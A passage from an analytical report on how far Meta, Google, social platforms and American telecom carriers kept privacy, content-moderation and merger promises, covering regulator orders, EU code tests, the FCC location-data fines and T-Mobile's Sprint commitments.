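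*US FTC fights Meta’s fresh attempt* (Yuan and Swift, 2026) described Meta's renewed bid to stop the commission after a setback in an appeals court. More recently, a lawyer for Meta argued before a federal judge in Washington that only the judge's court had authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. More than three years after the FTC made its accusation, the two sides were still disputing who could change the order, so the alleged breach remains unproven.

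American states have obtained much larger sums. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times about data privacy and other subjects (Law360, *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*), and a judge then ordered it to pay $25 billion (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). In August 2026 Meta also agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a suit by nearly every state and territory. The states had accused it of hiding evidence that its apps were addictive and of illegally collecting young children's data (Smalley, 2026, *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*). Neither case was about the FTC's order, but they make it harder to argue that a large platform can always treat a privacy penalty as a minor expense.

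Revenue is an imperfect measure of a penalty's size. A company deciding whether to break an order would compare the likely penalty with the money it would make from the breach, and nobody outside these companies has a good estimate of that amount. The chance of being caught also matters, as does the delay, because a fine that arrives nine years after the conduct began does little to deter a manager who expects to have moved on by then.

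### WhatsApp

Accounts of Facebook's 2014 purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp often conflate two statements that came out of the deal, only one of which was a promise.

When Facebook and WhatsApp announced their deal, WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum promised users in writing that nothing would change for them, and he later stressed that the service would go on respecting their privacy. In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would start sharing phone numbers and other account information with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's ads. It gave existing users 30 days to refuse the use of their data for ads. WhatsApp had openly withdrawn its earlier assurance after two and a half years.

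The other statement was to the European Commission, which had to decide whether to allow the merger. Facebook told officials that it could not reliably match people's WhatsApp and Facebook accounts automatically. This was a claim about what was technically possible in 2014, so its truth did not depend on what the company did later. In May 2017 the Commission concluded that the matching had already been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this. It fined the company €110 million, about 0.4 per cent of its 2016 revenue.

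Facebook replied that the errors were not intentional. The merger stood, because the European Commission's approval had not depended on the claim. The episode is evidence about how far regulators can trust what companies tell them, but it should not count as a broken promise.

### Google's cookie commitments

Google also made two kinds of promise about third-party cookies. These cookies come from a site other than the one a person is visiting, and they let advertising companies recognise that person across the web. Google announced on the Chromium Blog (2020) that it intended to remove them from its Chrome browser within two years, once it had developed replacements that met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers.

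Google moved the date for phasing out third-party cookies in Chrome from 2022 to 2023 and then to 2024, as 9to5Google's *Google delays when Chrome will phase out third-party cookies to 2024* reported. In July 2024 it decided to keep the cookies and ask each user whether to allow them, and in April 2025 it decided not to ask users after all. The British privacy regulator was "disappointed" by the July 2024 decision, according to AdExchanger. Google had described the phase-out as an intention and attached conditions to it, and it announced each change openly, so the plan counts as withdrawn.

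Google's rivals had feared that it would carry out the plan, because they relied on these cookies to sell advertising, while Google had plenty of data from its own services. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021. By June Google had offered legally binding commitments, which it later strengthened. The CMA accepted them in February 2022 and ended the investigation. Google agreed to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the privacy regulator in designing the replacements, and avoid favouring its own advertising business. The commitments did not require Google to remove the cookies.

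Google was closely supervised. According to the CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes*, Google had to publish regular progress reports, and ING Bank, which Google appointed with the CMA's approval, monitored the rules on data use and discrimination with a technical expert's help. The CMA (2023) found that Google had complied in the first quarter of that year. The CMA (2024) found the same for April to September 2024, and ING reported no breaches in the following three months.

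This is a better record than any of the others here, but Google also had an easier task. Consulting people and writing reports cost a company of its size little. The commitment most likely to hurt its advertising business limited how it could use its own data, but would have applied only once Google removed the cookies. It never removed them, so nobody knows whether it would have kept to the limit.

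In May 2025, Google asked to be released from its commitments. All fifteen organisations that responded to a public consultation opposed this, and some worried that Google might revive its plan once released. One advertising technology company said it understood that Google had rejected an attempt to update the commitments, and that people would see a release as capitulation. In its decision of 17 October, the CMA (2025) replied that the updates would have concerned the choice screen, which Google had since abandoned. Its competition concerns had depended on Google removing the cookies, so the CMA ended the commitments and noted that it could investigate again if Google changed course. Google's rivals could at least object before they lost their protection, whereas nobody could when the advertisers stopped working on Do Not Track.

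The table uses the outcomes defined earlier and gives penalties as a share of the company's revenue in the year before it paid.

| Promise or statement | Outcome | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor principles, checked in 2008 | At most 31–55% of current members met the basic terms of one principle, depending on how strict the test is | None found by 2008 |
| Advertisers' code, checked in 2011 | Kept in part; notice on 35%, later 50%, of pages checked | None found in the audit |
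| Do Not Track, 2012 | Never carried out; the advertisers said their conditions were not met | None |
| Google's FTC order, 2011 | Broken, according to the FTC; Google denied it | $22.5 million (0.06%) |
| Twitter's FTC order, 2011 | Broken, according to the FTC; Twitter called the conduct an error | $150 million (3%) |
| Facebook's FTC order, 2012 | Broken, according to the FTC; Facebook did not admit it | $5 billion (9%) |
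| Facebook's revised order, 2020 | Disputed | Undecided |
| WhatsApp's assurance to users, 2014 | Withdrawn in 2016 | None for the withdrawal itself |
| Facebook's statement to the European Commission, 2014 | A false statement of fact, so not scored as a promise | €110 million (0.4%) |
| Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, 2020 | Withdrawn in 2024–25 | None |
| Google's binding commitments to the CMA, 2022 | No breach found in the periods cited; one major limit never took effect | None |

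## Did internet platforms keep their promises about harmful content?

Outsiders tested most internet privacy promises once or twice, if at all. But the European Commission organised seven rounds of tests of the European Union's code on hate speech between 2016 and 2022, using much the same method each time. The tests found that platforms soon met the code's main promise and kept meeting it, but after 2020 they became slower and removed less content.

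### The hate speech code

EU countries must make it a crime to publicly incite violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a voluntary code with the European Commission for handling such speech online. Instagram, TikTok and six other services joined later.

The central promise, as the European Commission (2016) recorded it, was to review "the majority of valid notifications" in less than 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". This was not very demanding, since a platform could keep the promise by reviewing 51 of every 100 valid notifications within a day and leaving the other 49 for a month. The promise also set no target for how much content to remove.

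Civil society groups did most of the testing. *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes the process. For about six weeks, the groups looked for posts they considered illegal and reported them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignored a report, some groups could resend it through a channel for "trusted flaggers", a status platforms give to expert organisations. The groups recorded what each platform did and when, and the Commission published the totals. Twelve organisations took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh.

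| When the tests took place | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| Spring 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| Late 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| Late 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| November–December 2019 | 90.4% | 71% |
| March–April 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| March–May 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

The Commission published the results of the 2019 tests in June 2020, so people usually describe them as the figures for 2020.

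From the second round onwards, the platforms on average met their promise to review most notices within 24 hours. YouTube still fell short in the second round, at 43 per cent, but by late 2017 Facebook, Twitter and YouTube were each reviewing most notices in time. The European Commission's factsheet on the seventh round, *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022), described all the companies as still "on target". Yet in a single year Twitter had dropped from 82 to 54 per cent and Facebook from 82 to 64 per cent, and only TikTok had become faster.

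Věra Jourová, the commissioner who had launched the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, called it a success in 2020, according to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes EU Code of Conduct on countering illegal #HateSpeech online* (2020). By November 2022 she found the trend "worrying", and fellow commissioner Didier Reynders complained that companies had not reversed it as he had asked the year before (European Commission's *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022)). But the commissioners could not accuse the companies of breaking the 24-hour promise, because the companies had promised only to review more than half of reports within that time.

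The removal rate is harder to interpret, because the platforms did not always agree with the groups about what was illegal. In 2022 they left up 36 per cent of the reported posts. YouTube disputed 3 per cent of the cases it received. Facebook disputed 15.5 per cent but left up 31 per cent, so disagreement can explain at most about half of the posts it left up. Platforms also removed more of the most serious content, taking down 70 per cent of posts calling for murder or violence against a group, compared with 59 per cent of those that used insulting words or pictures.

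Part of the fall in removals came from a change in how the groups reported posts. In the 2019 tests, the removal rate was about 16 percentage points higher for posts reported through trusted flagger channels than for other reported posts, according to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021). The share of notices sent through those channels fell from 42 per cent in 2019 (1,851 of 4,364; European Commission, *Countering illegal hate speech online*, 2020) to 24 per cent in 2022. With the 2022 mix of channels, the 2019 removal rate would have been about 68 per cent instead of 71, so the change accounts for roughly three of the seven points by which the rate fell.

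The code probably didn't cause all of the earlier improvement, either. Germany had a similar arrangement with Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and a German child-protection organisation tested it three times in 2016 and early 2017. Facebook and Twitter did badly, and later in 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that mishandled complaints. The platforms were improving while a large member state was turning a similar promise into a legal duty.

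The tests also provided almost no information about whether platforms were deleting lawful posts, because the groups reported only posts that they considered illegal. The Commission nevertheless said in 2019 that there was "no sign of over-removal" (Fortune, 2019).

### Tests without warning

The Commission told the platforms roughly when the official tests would happen, but not the exact dates. Several groups suspected that the companies could work these out from a sudden change in complaints. One participant told Michalon that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew when they were being tested, but doubted that this affected how they handled hate speech.

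The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinates many of the groups, checked this by running unannounced tests with its partners, using nearly the same method as the official tests. INACH campaigns against online hate, so it has an interest in exposing failures, but the EU, which had an interest in the code succeeding, funded much of the testing.

| Unannounced test | Cases | Removed or restricted | Official result for comparison |
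|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2019, nine countries | 432 | 70.6% | 71.7%, all countries |
| January–February 2020, nine countries | 484 | 58% | 71%, all countries |
| April–May 2021, five countries | 658 | 60.5% | 62.8%, same countries |
| May–June 2022, five countries | 269 | Similar, except on YouTube | Same countries |

In three of the four tests, the overall removal rate was close to the official rate. In 2019, INACH found a difference of 1.1 percentage points. *First Shadow Monitoring Report 2021* (Feijoo and Berecz, 2021) made a fairer comparison, using official results from the same five countries, and found a difference of 2.3 points. Twitter's removal rate was about 10 points higher in that unannounced test than in the official one.

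Some of the 13-point gap in early 2020 may come from the choice of countries, because INACH's *Monitoring Report* (2020) compared results from nine countries with an official round that covered 24. The results also differed greatly by platform. After an ordinary user's complaint, Instagram removed 76 per cent of the posts and Facebook 71 per cent, but YouTube removed 26 per cent and Twitter 14 per cent.

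YouTube did worse in all four unannounced tests than in the official ones. In 2019 it removed or restricted 68 per cent of the reported content, nearly 18 points less than in the previous official round. *Final Shadow Monitoring Report 2022* (Schoorl and Feijoo, 2022) found that it removed 37 per cent in the unannounced test, compared with 92 per cent in the same countries a few weeks earlier. The 37 per cent figure matches seven removals out of 19 cases, so it could easily be off by 20 points in either direction. But a drop this large, in the same direction as in the three earlier tests, is unlikely to be chance. These results fit the suspicion that YouTube behaved differently when it expected a test, but they cannot rule out that the groups had found different kinds of posts.

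The platforms did noticeably worse on speed, which was what they had promised. In 2021 the share of cases they reviewed within 24 hours was almost 13 percentage points lower than in the official round. In early 2020 they visibly dealt with only 44 per cent of ordinary users' complaints in that time, less than the promised majority. However, outsiders cannot see a review, so INACH counted one only if the post disappeared or the platform replied. If a moderator looked at a post within an hour and left it up without replying, the review would not have counted. In 2022 YouTube did not answer any complaints in the unannounced test and therefore scored zero for speed, although it removed some posts.

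Schoorl and Feijoo's figures also cast doubt on how widely companies kept the promise during the official tests. In the official round of 2022, Facebook, Twitter and Instagram each met the target across Europe as a whole, but each dealt with fewer than half of complaints within 24 hours in the five countries compared. The code did not specify whether a company had to reach a majority in every country.

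### Where performance was worst

Platforms failed much more often in some countries than the European averages suggested. *The Outliers* (Berecz, 2019) reported that a Polish group sent Facebook 52 hateful posts during the 2019 test, and Facebook removed none of them. In Greece, platforms took no action on 34 of 36 posts. In Slovakia, Facebook removed 62 per cent of 50 posts. Rafał Pankowski, a co-founder of the Polish group, said that Poland's government had been pressing Facebook to leave extremist content up.

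INACH had left these three countries out of its main 2019 results, partly for funding reasons and partly because it did not want an average to hide such unusual findings. Including them would have lowered the share of posts that platforms acted on from 71 to about 59 per cent. The official round included countries with poor results, so the two rates appeared to match in 2019 partly because INACH had left these three out.

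A later project found equally wide differences. According to Michalon, platforms reviewed 98 per cent of the content that groups reported in Estonia and Slovakia, but 2 per cent of what a group reported in Romania. The Romanian sample contained 100 posts, too many for chance to explain the low rate.

The type of content mattered too. *Shadow monitoring of illegal antisemitic hate speech* (Cambruzzi, 2024) describes how four organisations reported 473 antisemitic posts in French, Italian, Romanian and Spanish. Platforms removed 12 per cent in October 2022, 16 per cent in April 2023 and 45 per cent in October 2023. All three rates were well below the 64 per cent removed in the last official round, but that round covered many kinds of hatred and included reports from trusted flaggers. Some of the antisemitic posts used code words, such as "the Austrian painter" for Hitler, which moderators may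 have missed.

The rise to 45 per cent came after the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, had begun to apply to the largest services, but the law may not have caused it. The groups did the last round three weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, and many of the posts they found on X, formerly Twitter, were unusually violent, which may have made them easier to recognise.

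The longest unannounced check began in January 2023, when INACH and 21 other groups started to monitor five platforms continuously. Michalon compared their figures for 2023 and 2024 with the code's targets and found that most companies fell well short on average. The samples were much larger than before, from about 1,700 to 7,200 cases per platform. This is the strongest evidence that the official results were too favourable, at least for that period.

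There was no official round to compare it with, because the Commission cancelled the one planned for 2023 and paid for a smaller unannounced test instead. The official record therefore stopped just after results had fallen for two rounds. An official told Michalon that the round was cancelled because the revision of the code had just begun. Someone from one of the groups gave a more political explanation, saying the Commission did not want to put "extra pressure" on the companies while negotiating with them.

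### The revised code

In January 2025 the Commission and the EU's board of national regulators brought a revised version of the code under the DSA. *The Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online +* (European Commission, 2025) lists twelve signatories, including all the large platforms that had taken part in the earlier tests. Signing remains voluntary, and a company that follows the code does not automatically comply with the law (European Commission, 2025). But independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest services are keeping to it, which gives the promise stronger legal backing than it had in 2016.

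The first tests under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025, and the Commission published the results on 10 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026) reports that organisations in 24 countries sent 3,356 notices, and that platforms reviewed 57.7 per cent within 24 hours and removed 60.6 per cent of the content. The European Commission concluded in *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) that the platforms had kept the promise, which the code now defines as at least 50 per cent.

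Electron Libre wrote that the removal rate had declined slightly since 2022. The Commission had warned against comparing the rate with 2022 because it had substantially changed the method.

Every platform in the test except X said that a "significant share" of the notices was either disputed or mistaken. Many of the alleged mistakes seem to have been real, because testers had used the wrong reporting channels. TikTok received 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. It disputed 13, about 4 per cent of the total, and settled four of those disputes with the testers while the data were being checked.

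INACH published its own results for the same weeks in its *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 2,000 cases. Instagram dealt with 82 per cent of complaints within 24 hours, TikTok with 77 per cent, Facebook with 72, X with 55 and YouTube with 20. Of the complaints YouTube received, 74 per cent showed no sign of having been reviewed. YouTube removed 27 per cent of the content that ordinary users reported, while TikTok and Facebook each removed about 60 per cent. Platforms took down none of the posts that testers reported in Maltese, even when the testers supplied a translation.

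According to INACH's *Q2 Digest Bulletin 2026* (2026), the Commission's results differed because the Commission had excluded disputed and mistaken cases. Excluding a complaint sent to the wrong address is reasonable, but excluding disputed cases is harder to defend because it gives a platform some influence over its own score. On INACH's figures, YouTube clearly missed the target, although it may again have reviewed some of the complaints it didn't answer, without anyone reporting those reviews.

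A fast review also does little good if the platform makes the wrong decision. The Slovak group digiQ found in 2025 that TikTok typically assessed complaints within half an hour but left nearly 80 per cent of the content online. On Facebook, the median wait for an ordinary user's complaint was 41 days. Platforms removed over 85 per cent of the illegal content when expert organisations reported it through their special channels (INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report*). Official tests that include many expert reports will therefore overstate how well platforms handle ordinary users' complaints.

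People can now challenge a platform's decision before independent bodies. In the year to March 2026, one of these, Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70 per cent of them (Euronews, 2026). Users appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, so this figure is much higher than the platforms' overall error rate.

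### The disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's first code on disinformation in 2018. It covered issues such as political advertising, fake accounts and the money that misleading websites earn from ads. A longer version followed in 2022, with 44 commitments, including some on fact-checking and researchers' access to data. This version has been part of the Digital Services Act (DSA) system since July 2025.

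This code has no equivalent of the 24-hour test. Each company fills in a form listing the commitments it accepts, then reports on its own progress. A company can therefore improve its record by dropping the commitments it isn't keeping.

Twitter left the code in May 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Later that year the Commission said that the platform, by then called X, had the largest ratio of disinformation posts, according to EUbusiness. X still had to obey the DSA after leaving the code.

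The European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which represents fact-checking organisations, reviewed the large platforms in January 2024 and concluded that most were far from fulfilling their promises to work with fact-checkers. Its members have a financial interest, since platforms pay some of them for this work. But the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. It found that the efforts of Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok in the first half of 2024 were limited and inconsistent. The companies' reports often listed activities without evidence of their results.

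In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from all the code's fact-checking commitments before they became part of the DSA system. It said adding fact-checks to search results and YouTube videos "simply isn't appropriate or effective for our services", and argued that its existing methods had worked well during the many elections of 2024. The timing suggests that Google was more willing to accept these commitments when they had less legal weight, although it may also have thought they were a bad idea from the start.

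Meta remained a signatory to the code. Its *Report March 2026* (2026), its seventh under the code's 2022 version, covers Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, and the commitments Meta had selected in January 2025.

### Two claims that outsiders checked

In October 2020, a week before the American presidential election, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told a Senate committee that the company had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup, a news organisation, was paying a national panel of Facebook users to share what the site showed them. In January 2021 it reported that Facebook had kept recommending political groups to panel members throughout December, especially to those who had voted for Donald Trump.

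Facebook blamed technical problems in a reply to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked about the findings. That may be true, since the company had to identify political groups among millions of others and would probably have missed some even if it had tried hard. The panel could not show how many recommendations Facebook had blocked, but it did show that the company's unqualified statement to the Senate was wrong. Nobody outside Facebook could have known that without the panel.

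The second test was of Instagram. Meta had announced many tools over the years to protect teenagers on the service, and in 2024 it began to put them into "Teen Accounts" with stricter settings. In September 2025 Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy published the audit *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* with several child-safety organisations. They tried 47 of the tools using test accounts set up as teenagers and adults. Eight worked as Meta had described, nine reduced harm but had limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available.

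Meta replied that the audit misrepresented its work and misstated how the tools worked. It said teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and received less unwanted contact.

Both could be partly right, because a few effective settings might do more good than dozens of minor ones. The audit's total also combines tools that failed with tools that Meta had discontinued. Béjar and the campaign groups were already critics of Meta, but others could repeat their tests. Even if the auditors misjudged several tools, a regulator still could not safely assume that a feature works because the company has announced it.

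| Promise or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hate speech code: review most valid notices within 24 hours | Kept to the letter in official tests, on average from 2017; unannounced tests gave worse results, especially for YouTube |
| Revised hate speech code, tested in 2025 | Kept, according to the Commission; YouTube fell far short on INACH's count |
| Disinformation code | Kept in part; X withdrew in 2023 and Google withdrew from the fact-checking commitments in 2025 |
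| Facebook's claim to have stopped recommending political groups | Kept in part at best; Facebook blamed technical problems |
| Instagram's safety tools for teenagers | Kept in part; 8 of 47 worked as described, which Meta disputes |

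## Did telephone and broadband companies keep their promises?

In June 2018 the four largest American mobile carriers promised to stop selling their customers' locations to data brokers. All four did stop, but they took between eight and eleven months, and one signed new contracts with the brokers during that time. The industry kept some other promises much better, including one to warn customers before they ran up extra charges.

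### Selling customers' locations

Mobile carriers have to know roughly where each phone is to connect calls. AT&T, Sprint, T-Mobile and Verizon sold two brokers, LocationSmart and Zumigo, access to this information. The brokers resold it to dozens of other companies, such as roadside assistance services, and sometimes to other middlemen. The carriers mostly relied on the companies further down the chain to get customers' consent.

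On 10 May 2018 the New York Times showed how badly this could go wrong. Securus, which runs phone services for prisons, was letting police and prison officials look up the location of people's phones without their knowledge. Users had to upload a document authorising each search, but nobody checked it. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) against T-Mobile, a Missouri sheriff uploaded his car insurance policy and pages of training material, among other things, and obtained the locations of hundreds of people. (The FCC is the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator.)

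Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon pressed the carriers to stop selling customers' location data. On 15 June Verizon wrote to him that it was "initiating a process to terminate" its agreements with the brokers, and within days the other three carriers had made similar pledges, according to StateScoop's *Big wireless carriers pledge to stop selling location data to third parties*. T-Mobile made its pledge after Wyden complained that the company seemed "content to keep selling" the data, in a message reproduced in his office's *Following Wyden's Investigation, Verizon Pledges to End Contracts* (2018). John Legere, T-Mobile's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the company "will not sell customer location data to shady middlemen", according to Fortune's *Verizon halts sale of some phone location data* (2018).

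The pledges left the carriers a lot of discretion. Verizon had promised to start a process, AT&T did not say how long its withdrawal would take, and Legere did not define "shady middlemen". AT&T also exempted services it thought benefited the public, such as fraud prevention.

The FCC later used its legal powers to find out what each carrier had done.

| Carrier | What it did after the pledge | When it stopped supplying the brokers |
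|---|---|---|
| T-Mobile | Told the brokers in late October that it would not renew their contracts | 8 February 2019 |
| AT&T | Cut off 36 companies by the end of 2018 but kept supplying others | 29 March 2019 |
| Verizon | Ended all but four arrangements by 30 November 2018 | 30 March 2019 |
| Sprint | Ended its contracts, then signed new ones | 31 May 2019 |

Verizon came closest to doing what people had expected. The four arrangements it kept into 2019 were all for roadside assistance, and it told the FCC it had stopped approving new uses of the data while it wound the programme down. T-Mobile could have ended its contracts with 30 days' notice, but it waited four months after Legere's pledge and then told the brokers it would let them run until March 2019.

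Sprint's record is the worst. It gave both brokers notice on 20 June 2018 but was already planning to relaunch the programme. In August it signed new agreements with LocationSmart to supply two companies. Its contract with Zumigo ended on 18 September, but Sprint renewed it in full on 16 October. The FCC found that the renewal gave all of Zumigo's earlier clients access again. Anyone who had relied on Sprint's pledge would reasonably have expected the agreements to stay terminated, although Sprint could say that it had terminated them.

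In January 2019 Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a T-Mobile phone. The data had passed from T-Mobile to Zumigo and then to MicroBilt, which served the bail bond industry. MicroBilt had also been receiving AT&T and Sprint data, but Verizon had already cut off Zumigo. Two days after Cox's article appeared, AT&T announced that it would stop supplying the brokers altogether, even for services "with clear consumer benefits", as quoted by the FCC. The article therefore probably did more than AT&T's pledge to cause its complete withdrawal.

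The carriers called the abuse a fringe case. Cox (2019) then reported in *Hundreds of Bounty Hunters Had Access* that bail bond companies had used another secret service to make tens of thousands of location requests. These requests show that the carriers had failed to control the data for a long time before making their 2018 pledges. They are not evidence that anyone broke those pledges, because the service had closed in 2017.

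### The fines and the Supreme Court

In April 2024 the FCC (2024) fined the four carriers a total of $196 million. T-Mobile, which had by then bought Sprint, owed $80 million for its own conduct and $12 million for Sprint's. AT&T owed $57 million and Verizon $47 million. The fines equalled about 0.12 per cent of 2023 revenue for T-Mobile, 0.05 per cent for AT&T and 0.04 per cent for Verizon.

The FCC fined the carriers for breaking the law, not for breaking their pledges. American law already required carriers to get customers' express consent before sharing their locations and to take reasonable measures to protect the data. The FCC found that the carriers had failed to do so, and had kept selling access after the Securus case without reasonable safeguards. Without that law, the FCC would have had much weaker grounds for acting, because the pledges set no deadline it could enforce.

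Verizon said it had "quickly and proactively cut off the fraudster, shut down the program", according to MediaPost's *Wireless Companies Fined Nearly $200M For Disclosing Customers' Locations*. The first part is fair, since Verizon ordered LocationSmart to cut off Securus the day after the New York Times article. But it took more than ten months after that to stop supplying the brokers. Two of the five FCC commissioners dissented from the fines. According to RCR Wireless News' *FCC levies fines against carriers for LBS information misuse*, one of them, Brendan Carr, pointed out that the carriers had all ended their programmes, so the fines did not address anything they were still doing. He also thought the case belonged to the FTC.

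The carriers paid the fines and went to court, arguing that the FCC had denied them their constitutional right to a jury. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, threw out AT&T's fine. But the appeals court in Washington upheld the fines against T-Mobile and Sprint, and the Second Circuit, in New York, upheld Verizon's the following month, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Verizon's $47 Million FCC Penalty Upheld by Second Circuit*.

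On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with the FCC by eight votes to one, leaving in place its power to issue fines. But *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (Whitehurst, 2026) reports that the government had conceded that companies did not have to pay such fines straight away. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FCC's orders "did not create an obligation to pay". As Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) explains, a carrier can wait for the Justice Department to sue for the money, so a company that wants to delay payment now has a clear way to do it.

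The companies that had already paid then tried to get their money back. In August the Supreme Court refused to reconsider Verizon's case, which left its penalty in place (Betz, 2026, *Supreme Court rejects Verizon effort to get $46.9M FCC fine refund*). It turned down T-Mobile's request in December. AT&T could still get a refund because the Supreme Court had sent its case back to the Fifth Circuit. That court will hear arguments about a refund on 2 February 2027 (Neenan, 2026, *Supreme Court Denies T-Mobile Request to Pursue FCC Fine Refund*), more than eight and a half years after the pledges.

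### Charges that nobody ordered

American phone companies have long put other firms' charges on their customers' bills. This is convenient for customers who buy a service such as voicemail from another company, but it also lets a dishonest firm charge anyone whose phone number it knows. Adding a charge that the customer never authorised is called "cramming".

Complaints about cramming, the practice of adding unauthorized charges to phone bills, rose sharply in the late 1990s. In 1998 the FCC brought together the largest local phone companies, which produced voluntary guidelines for screening the firms they billed for, checking that customers had agreed to charges, and handling complaints. Congress considered legislation but left the problem largely to the industry.

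In July 2011, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported finding that phone companies were placing about 300 million third-party charges a year on landline bills, worth more than $2 billion. The phone companies had earned over $1 billion in a decade from this billing.

The $2 billion includes charges that customers had agreed to, so it is not an estimate of fraud. The Senate staff concluded that a large share was unauthorised, but nobody had checked a random sample of all the charges. The best evidence concerns individual firms. In the FTC's case against a company called Inc21, a survey found that about 97 per cent of the people billed had not agreed to buy anything, and only about 5 per cent knew they were paying. Inc21 was suspected of fraud, so its figures must be worse than average, but they show that a firm with almost no genuine customers could get past the phone companies' screening.

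The guidelines may have kept out some dishonest firms, but there is no good count from 1998, so nobody can say how much worse things would have been without them. The phone companies had a reason not to check charges carefully, since they earned money whether or not the customer had agreed to them. In 2012, after the Senate investigation, AT&T and Verizon said they would stop putting most other companies' charges on landline bills.

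By then the same problem had spread to mobile phones. The mobile industry's own voluntary rules required customers to confirm twice that they wanted a service charged to their bill. In 2014 and 2015 the four national carriers agreed to pay about $353 million in total to settle federal and state cases over unauthorised charges. According to the FTC, carriers had kept a third or more of the money from some of these charges. The mobile carriers had seen the landline guidelines fail but still relied on a similar arrangement, while collecting a larger share of the proceeds.

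### Verizon's fibre in New York

In 2008 New York City gave Verizon a franchise to sell television over its fibre-optic network, FiOS. In return, Verizon agreed to make the service available to every household in the city by the end of June 2014. The franchise was a contract, so the city could enforce it in court.

Verizon said in late 2014 that it had finished building its fibre network, but city auditors concluded in a June 2015 report that it had not. They disagreed partly about what it meant for fibre to "pass" a home. Verizon thought it was enough to run cable near a building and connect the residents later. The city thought the company had to bring the network close enough to each building to provide service on request, and its auditors found that many people had been waiting a year or more.

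Verizon blamed landlords who would not let its engineers in. Some landlords probably did delay the work, since Verizon could not enter their buildings without permission. But the company had known in 2008 that most New Yorkers live in apartment buildings, and landlords' refusals did not explain why it had not laid cable on some streets.

The city sued in 2017, alleging that the network passed only 2.2 million of about 3.1 million homes. In November 2020 Verizon settled, agreeing to reach another 500,000 households by July 2023, with at least 125,000 of them in the districts with the worst internet access. The new deadline was nine years later than the original one. Still, the city had a contract to sue over, which an ordinary voluntary pledge would not have given it.

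Verizon's 2018 settlement with the New York State Public Service Commission, which people sometimes confuse with this case, was mainly about poor service on the company's old copper telephone lines. Verizon agreed to make repairs and to install more fibre in other parts of the state, but the agreement did not settle whether it had kept its promise to the city.

### What T-Mobile promised when it bought Sprint

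T-Mobile completed its purchase of Sprint in April 2020, leaving the United States with three large mobile carriers instead of four. To win approval, it had made promises about jobs, prices and its network, and had agreed to help create a new fourth carrier. Some of these promises were binding merger conditions, but the main promise about jobs was not.

In 2019 Legere wrote that the merger would create jobs "from day one", and that by 2024 the combined company would employ 11,000 more people than the two companies would have separately. Together they had about 80,000 employees before the merger. T-Mobile had about 75,000 at the end of 2020, 67,000 at the end of 2023 and 70,000 at the end of 2024.

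These figures don't quite prove that T-Mobile broke its promise, because the promise was relative to what would have happened without the merger. Sprint was losing customers and might have cut many jobs on its own. But T-Mobile kept its promise only if the two companies, had they stayed separate, would together have shrunk to about 59,000 employees by 2024, a loss of more than a quarter. That seems unlikely, so T-Mobile probably broke the promise by a wide margin.

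T-Mobile did better on prices. It had told the FCC that it would offer the same or better plans for three years after the merger, and it seems to have largely done so. In 2024, about a year after the commitment expired, it raised prices on many older plans. Some of those customers were angry because T-Mobile had promised in 2017 that only they could change what they paid. T-Mobile pointed to a narrower version in its small print, which said that it would pay the final month's bill of a customer who left because of a price rise. T-Mobile waited for its promise to the regulator to expire, but it reinterpreted its promise to customers, which had no end date.

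T-Mobile also appears to have met its main network target of covering 97 per cent of Americans with 5G within three years. The promise suited the company, since a better network was one of its reasons for buying Sprint.

The plan for a fourth competitor failed. Under a settlement with the Justice Department, T-Mobile sold Boost, Sprint's prepaid brand with more than nine million customers, to the satellite television company Dish in July 2020. T-Mobile also had to let Dish use its network while Dish built its own. Dish reported that it had met its June 2023 deadline to cover 70 per cent of the population, but Boost lost about two million customers in its first few years under Dish. In 2025 Dish's parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell much of its radio spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX, and to run Boost mainly over AT&T's network.

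T-Mobile and Dish both did much of what the settlement required, although they argued about how well T-Mobile was cooperating. The regulators wrongly assumed that selling a business and building a network would produce a lasting competitor. That also depended on attracting customers, which a company cannot promise to do.

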